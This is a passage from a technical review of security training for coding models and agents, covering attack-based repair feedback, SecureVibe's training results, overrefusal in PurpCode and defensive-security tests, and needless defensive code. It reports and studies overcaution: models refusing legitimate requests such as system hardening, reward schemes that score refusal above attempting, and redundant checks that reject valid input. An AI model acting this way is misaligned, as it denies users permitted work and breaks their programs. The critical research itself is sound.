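FALCON, which attacks the running program, covers some of these cases. One of its 21 fixed rules reports a violation if the program creates a file that other users can access, no matter how the code sets the permissions. None of the rules covers certificate checks, although the language model that judges unclear cases during repair might catch a faulty one. FALCON chooses its targets from the functions, methods and classes that the agent changed, so it has nothing to attack if a patch changes only a configuration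 file.

Training has the same gap. Some datasets include unsafe settings when they appear in code, and DiSCo has an example with a missing certificate check. But the token masks and rewards in the earlier sections apply to a function or a single program, and none of them lowers a model's score for an unsafe configuration file or for a command it ran during a task. A model trained to avoid `verify=False` in Python might also avoid `curl -k` in a script, but none of these papers tests that.

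### Repair while the agent works

Le and colleagues also used FALCON to help agents fix their code on SusVibes. Before the agent submits its patch, FALCON attacks the changed code and reports any successful attack, and the agent tries again, for up to five rounds. This repairs code at run time but doesn't train the model, so the model is no more likely to write secure code on the next task.

With this feedback, GPT-5.4's joint rate in OpenCode rose from 28.5% (53 tasks) to 32.8% (61 tasks). Its average across the three agent programs rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. Three other models gained between 3.2 and 4.8 points on average, and none of the four lost functionality on average.

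Those gains are consistent but small. On CWEval's short programs, the same kind of feedback raised the joint rate of GPT-5.4 models by about 25 points. The difference may be partly because an attack on one changed function often can't reproduce conditions elsewhere in the repository, as with Django's login timing, but Le and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### A model trained on repository tasks

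A limited search found one security-trained model with results on SusVibes. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 35B as a coding agent on tasks that require either adding a feature to an existing repository or building a web backend from scratch.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 1,648 successful examples from a larger model, MiniMax M2.7. In these examples, the agent completes an ordinary coding task, identifies the CWEs that a feature might involve, or writes a test that distinguishes a vulnerable version from a secure one.

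The researchers then tried two kinds of further training. The first is GRPO with a reward based on tests that run the code. A patch gets 1 if it works and is secure, 0.5 if it works but is insecure, and −0.5 if it doesn't work, even if it passes the security tests. Invalid patches get −0.75 or −1. This avoids a problem with REAL's reward, which could give broken code with no detected vulnerabilities the same score as working code that was vulnerable.

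The second method adds *self-distillation*, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has more information. The copy gets a detailed hint about the vulnerability, and training moves the model's predictions without the hint towards the copy's predictions with it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *x* is the ordinary task, *x̃* is the task with the hint, *y* is what the model wrote without the hint, and *D* measures the difference between two probability distributions. This helps because every token provides a training signal even if none of the model's attempts is secure. In the reinforcement learning data, only about 15% of attempts at the repository tasks both worked and were secure, compared with 30% for the web backends.

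SecureVibe's results on CWEs that appear in neither training set are:

| Model | SusVibes (78 tasks): works | Works and secure | BaxBench (140 tasks): works | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.5% | 7.7% | 31.4% | 10.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 30.8% | 12.8% | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Then GRPO | 33.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Then hints | 38.5% | 19.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |

On SusVibes, training with hints raised the number of working, secure solutions from 6 to 15. The total number of working solutions also rose, from 16 to 30, so the share of them that were secure went from 38% to 50%. If that share had stayed at 38%, about 11 solutions would have been secure, so more than half of the gain came from producing more working solutions. On BaxBench, the secure share with hints was 34% both before and after training. GRPO raised it to 45%.

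A weakness is "unseen" here if its exact CWE number is missing from the training data. BaxBench has three unseen CWEs, including unrestricted file upload (CWE-434). Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement on CWE-434 to its similarity to path traversal, which was in the training data. SVEN's gains on buffer errors had a similar explanation.

Results for weaknesses of all kinds were also mixed. On 420 web backend tasks not used for fine-tuning, fine-tuning alone raised the joint rate from 18.5% to 32.2%. On 100 repository tasks, it lowered the rate from 13.3% to 12.7%, and training with hints then raised it to 15.3%. The 15.3% may be too high, because the training with hints appears to have used the same 100 tasks. The training didn't harm general programming ability, since the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%.

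The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the security work in 166 of its own functionally correct solutions to SusVibes tasks. Code that addressed the task's actual vulnerability correlated with passing the security tests (0.47), but adding security code of any kind did not (−0.12). For security testing, the corresponding correlations were 0.20 and −0.19. Harder tasks may prompt more security work, so the negative correlations are not evidence that unrelated precautions do harm. But the results suggest that a general habit of adding precautions does little good unless the model works out which one the task needs.

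Naming the weakness doesn't solve this either. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which CWE to avoid, its joint rate rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. In SecureVibe's experiments, hints that only named the CWE barely helped, while hints that gave specific attack inputs and the expected safe behaviour helped more. Models seem to have difficulty working out how a known type of flaw threatens the particular code they are writing.

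### Whether lower rates are enough

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* argues that methods like these can't make generated code secure, because they only change probabilities. Its example is SVEN, which makes secure code more likely but can't rule out a flaw in any particular program. The most important flaws are often rare and need an unusual chain of conditions to trigger. Checking the code afterwards with a language model or automated attacks can't rule out flaws either, because a large program has too many possible paths to explore. An attacker can focus on one target for as long as necessary, and may have a better model next year.

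The paper's alternative is constrained decoding with hard rules, such as a bounds check on every array access. This is difficult for models that write from left to right, because a partial program that hasn't yet cleaned a visitor's input may do so later. The paper therefore favours *diffusion models*, which generate a whole program at once. It also claims that most security fixes are local, often only one or two lines long. The fixes in SusVibes are larger, averaging about 30 lines in 1.6 files, although they come from commits that also changed tests, which may favour larger fixes. A hard constraint also guarantees only the property it specifies, so a rule requiring bounds checks wouldn't catch a disabled certificate check.

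Statistical training can't guarantee secure code, but a lower rate of flaws can still help when other checks follow. At SVEN's original rates, about 41 of 100 programs would be vulnerable without the prefix and 8 with it. If a later review catches four fifths of them, about 8 and 1.5 get through, which greatly reduces harm and repair work. But an attacker may need only one vulnerable program, and with an average of 1.5 remaining, there is still a 79% chance that at least one of the 100 is vulnerable.

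This calculation assumes that the review is equally good at catching the remaining flaws, which may not be true. Suppose a model writes 40 vulnerable programs and an analyzer catches 30 of them, so 10 get through. Training on that analyzer's findings might remove exactly those 30, and the same 10 would still get through. Training therefore adds the most protection when it removes flaws that the later checks would miss.

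It also matters whether those checks happen. SusVibes is meant to represent coding by people who describe what they want and barely review the code. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, 79% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions in SWE-agent were insecure, and someone who relied only on functional tests would have accepted all of the insecure ones.

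## Refusals and needless defensive code

Security training can also make a model too cautious. One result is *overrefusal*, in which the model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Another is needless defensive code, where the model does the task but adds checks or restrictions that the task doesn't need. Some of these only add clutter, but others break the program. For example, a model might write this sign-up function:

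```python
if not re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z]+", name):
    raise ValueError("invalid name")
db.execute("INSERT INTO users (name) VALUES (?)", (name,))
```

The filter accepts only unaccented letters, so O'Brien, José and Anne-Marie can't sign up. The parameterized query on the last line already makes quotation marks harmless, so the filter doesn't need to block them to prevent SQL injection. A test that signs up Ann won't reveal that the filter rejects valid names, and neither will a static analyzer. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes this warning in its guidance for coding agents: "a defensive check that rejects a valid case is a new bug".

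### Where refusals come from

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates overrefusal with the prompt "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a program. Developers usually teach refusal by pairing harmful requests with refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the model then learns to refuse when it sees wording common in those requests, even harmless wording.

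Teaching a model to write secure code doesn't require refusals, and the pairs of vulnerable and fixed code in SVEN, SafeCoder and ProSec contain none. Developers add refusals when they also want the model to turn away attackers, as in PurpCode, where about a quarter of the prompts in the rule-learning stage are requests for help with attacks.

PurpCode's instructions for generating training examples can also lead to a refusal where a safe answer exists. The model must check any code the user supplies and, if it finds a vulnerability, go straight to formulating a refusal, though a later step allows partial help. It could therefore refuse a developer who pastes in a function with a hard-coded password and asks for a different date format. In one example from the paper, the user asks for a program that sends an email and says to ignore security. The model refuses, although it could have written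 the program securely.

PurpCode's reinforcement learning reward adds to this pressure. About 30% of its basic code-security prompts ask the model to edit or extend code that is already vulnerable. The model scores 1 if it makes the edit and fixes the flaw, 0.8 if it refuses, and 0 if it makes the edit but leaves the flaw in place. A model that can't reliably fix the flaw may therefore score higher by refusing.

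### PurpCode's refusal tests

Liu and colleagues tested for overrefusal with two sets of coding prompts. The first is CyberSecEval's set of 750 harmless requests for code that could be mistaken for part of an attack. A language model labels each response as a refusal, irrelevant, unsafe or appropriate, and only appropriate responses count as answered.

The team built the second set, XSCode, because CyberSecEval's prompts are long and focus on apparent attacks. A language model wrote about 5,000 short requests for ordinary software features, each using a phrase associated with a particular weakness. For example, a request might use "raw query", a phrase associated with SQL injection, in asking for a function that produces a monthly sales report. Every request had to have a secure solution, and none could contain words such as "safely". A language model then filtered out unnatural requests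 and those that expressed a security preference, and six graduate students spent a total of 24 hours choosing the final 589.

The team also used XSTest and PHTest, which test for overrefusal outside programming. These are the percentages of prompts that each model answered acceptably:

| Model | CyberSecEval | XSCode | XSTest | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCode-32B | 92.7% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
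| o4-mini | 92.5% | 85.9% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.5% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.2% | 86.9% | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0% | 87.6% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.1% | 84.7% | 97.6% | 98.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that PurpCode refuses less than o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on both coding sets. On CyberSecEval, however, it refuses only one or two fewer prompts than o4-mini, so the two are effectively tied. Liu and colleagues also call o4-mini the second-best model on XSCode, but both Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher.

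XSCode fails a response if the model refuses or if CodeGuru reports a finding in its code, so the scores give only an upper limit on refusals. PurpCode refused at most 6.5% of the prompts and o4-mini at most 14.1%, but o4-mini may have refused none and written more code that CodeGuru flagged. PurpCode was trained using CodeGuru's results, so its lead on XSCode could come entirely from having fewer CodeGuru findings.

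The comparison favours PurpCode in two other ways. Every model received a system prompt that forbids insecure code, even in demonstrations. PurpCode was trained with a very similar prompt, while the other models may refuse more often with it than they normally would. The judge for the CyberSecEval prompts also had the same instructions as the judge that rewarded PurpCode during training for answering basic security questions.

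Tests before and after training give a better idea of what the training did. The last column gives the share of safe responses when the user asks for help with a cyberattack:

| Model and training | CyberSecEval, harmless | XSCode | CyberSecEval, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, original | 90.1% | 83.9% | 99.1% |
| 14B, SafeCoder | 26.3% | 51.1% | 99.5% |
| 14B, ProSec | 94.3% | 96.3% | 82.5% |
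| 14B, rule learning | 93.9% | 84.7% | 99.1% |
| 14B, then reinforcement learning | 97.9% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| 32B, original | 84.4% | 86.6% | 98.0% |
| 32B, rule learning | 62.5% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| 32B, then reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 93.5% | 99.2% |

After rule learning, the 32B model failed to answer about 281 of the 750 harmless requests, up from 117. Reinforcement learning then reduced this to about 55. The mix of prompts may explain part of this, since a quarter of the prompts in rule learning asked for help with attacks, compared with about 6% in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for answering harmless security questions. But rule learning didn't make the 14B model refuse more, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

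SafeCoder's result is the most extreme. Liu and colleagues attribute it to overrefusal, which is odd because SafeCoder's security data contains only programs. Some of the failures may be bad answers rather than refusals, since the judge also counts irrelevant responses as unanswered and SafeCoder had damaged this model more generally, lowering its HumanEval+ score from 79.9% to 48.8%. SafeCoder also isn't designed for instruction-tuned models like this one.

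ProSec shows that training on secure code doesn't have to make a model refuse more. Its model answered more harmless requests than the original model, but it also gave more help with attacks, so it may have become less likely to refuse requests in general. A low overrefusal rate is only reassuring if the model still declines harmful requests, as the 32B PurpCode model does.

### Refusals to people defending computers

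General safety training can cause similar refusals without any secure-code training. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models refused 12.2% of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

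The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The wording may not be the only cause, because requests with these words often involve different tasks from requests without them. The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyze malware and none of the requests to read logs. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted refusals much better than one that used only whether the prompt contained suspicious words and claims of authorization.

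Telling the model that the work was authorized didn't help. Requests that mentioned authorization had a refusal rate of 21.8%, and when the researchers reworded the refused ones to leave out the mention, the rate for the group fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could come from trying again. The highest refusal rate, 50%, was for requests with both suspicious words and a claim of authorization. The other published rates imply there were only about ten of these requests, so the 50% figure is very uncertain.

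Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by matching phrases in the responses and also counted vague advice as a refusal, so the overall refusal rate includes some responses that offered limited help. Most relevant to secure coding, the models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system (change its settings to make it more difficult to attack). A person can rephrase a refused request, but a coding agent working alone might leave the system unchanged.

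### How training could add needless checks

A model could learn to write needless checks from an analyzer's false findings. Suppose a project already validates file names in a function that the analyzer doesn't recognize. The model writes four working, secure programs. Three rely on the existing function, and the analyzer wrongly flags them. The fourth repeats the validation in a form the analyzer recognizes. If unit tests and the analyzer each supply half the reward, the first three programs get 0.5 and the fourth gets 1. GRPO then gives them advantages of −0.58 and 1.73, so the update favours the redundant check. With an accurate analyzer, all four would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from this group.

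The same thing can happen whenever this pattern appears. Le and colleagues cited this risk as a reason FALCON's reward penalizes only confirmed violations.

A finding can also be partly right and still encourage a bad fix. To compare CodeGuru with CodeQL, Liu and colleagues used a program by o4-mini that makes sure only one copy of a process runs at a time. It opens a file and locks it, and a second copy stops when it can't get the lock. CodeGuru flagged the open file as a resource leak, which the paper treats as a correct finding. The program does fail to close the file when another copy already holds the lock. But the usual fix for a leak would break it:

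```python
with open(pidfile, "a+") as f:
    fcntl.flock(f, fcntl.LOCK_EX | fcntl.LOCK_NB)
# Python has closed the file here, so the lock is gone
```

A second copy could now start while the first is still running. A test that runs one copy would pass, and CodeGuru would have no open file to flag. No published experiment shows a model learning this mistake, but PurpCode instructs its model to make sure that files and connections always close.

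The only direct observation of needless defensive code after security training comes from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*. Besides adding the extra error handling mentioned earlier, its preference-trained models sometimes used wrapper functions where a simpler library call would have done. The paper doesn't report how often either happened.

*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) gives a more detailed example from general bug repair. A program that reads position reports from a device needed one check that enough data remained, but a language model added six. One of them made the program skip the time field when a message was cut short, so it read part of the time as status information and recorded a wrong position. The existing tests still passed because none of them used a message cut short in this way.

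### How to measure needless checks

A limited search found no study that measures how many extra lines, needless exceptions or rejections of valid input result from security training. Ordinary functional tests catch some of the harm. For example, a test that signs up a user named O'Brien would fail with the filter above. But a failed test doesn't show whether the cause is an excessive check or missing code, and functional tests don't catch a redundant check that never rejects anything.

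*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, is a useful example of how to measure needless defensive code. It has 200 pairs of tasks in real repositories. The tasks in each pair differ by one fact, which determines whether a precaution is needed. For example, the repository might show that two operations can never run at the same time, so the code doesn't need to guard against a conflict. The paper tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a language model to identify needless precautions.

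Depending on the model, 11.2% to 58.7% of runs included a precaution that the evidence had shown to be unnecessary, such as extra code, tests or backups. Of these runs, 92.7% still passed the task's tests, so a benchmark that only checks whether the code works would miss nearly all of them. Developers who reviewed successful runs would have accepted, without changes, 38% of those with needless precautions and 78% of the others.

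Even with evidence that a failure couldn't happen, the models still guarded against it in 30.2% of runs on average, compared with 39.2% without the evidence. Excessive work fell much more, from 78.5% of runs to 26.4%, when the user specified how much checking was enough. Luo and colleagues didn't study security training, so these results don't show whether it makes a model more or less likely to add needless checks.

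Researchers could use the same design to answer that question by testing a model before and after security training. In one version of a task, the file name would come from a visitor, and in the other, from a fixed list in the program. Researchers would attack the code written for the first version to test whether it is secure. They would also give the code for both versions unusual but valid inputs, such as the file name `report..final.pdf`, which a crude path-traversal filter would reject. They could then count the rejected valid inputs and compare the number of lines and exception handlers in programs that passed all the tests.

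They would also need to record how often the model adds a check in each version. Luo and colleagues measure *evidence responsiveness*, which is 1 minus the rate of a precaution when it isn't needed divided by its rate when it may be. These invented results show why both rates matter:

| Model | Adds the check when needed | Adds it when not needed | Evidence responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 75% |
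| Trained, learned when to check | 90% | 12% | 87% |
| Trained, learned to check more everywhere | 90% | 60% | 33% |

A check that is redundant now can become useful if someone later changes the code that makes it redundant. Reviewers would therefore have to agree on each pair before testing, and the task should state any assumptions about future changes. Without the second version of each task, the two trained models in the table would look equally good.
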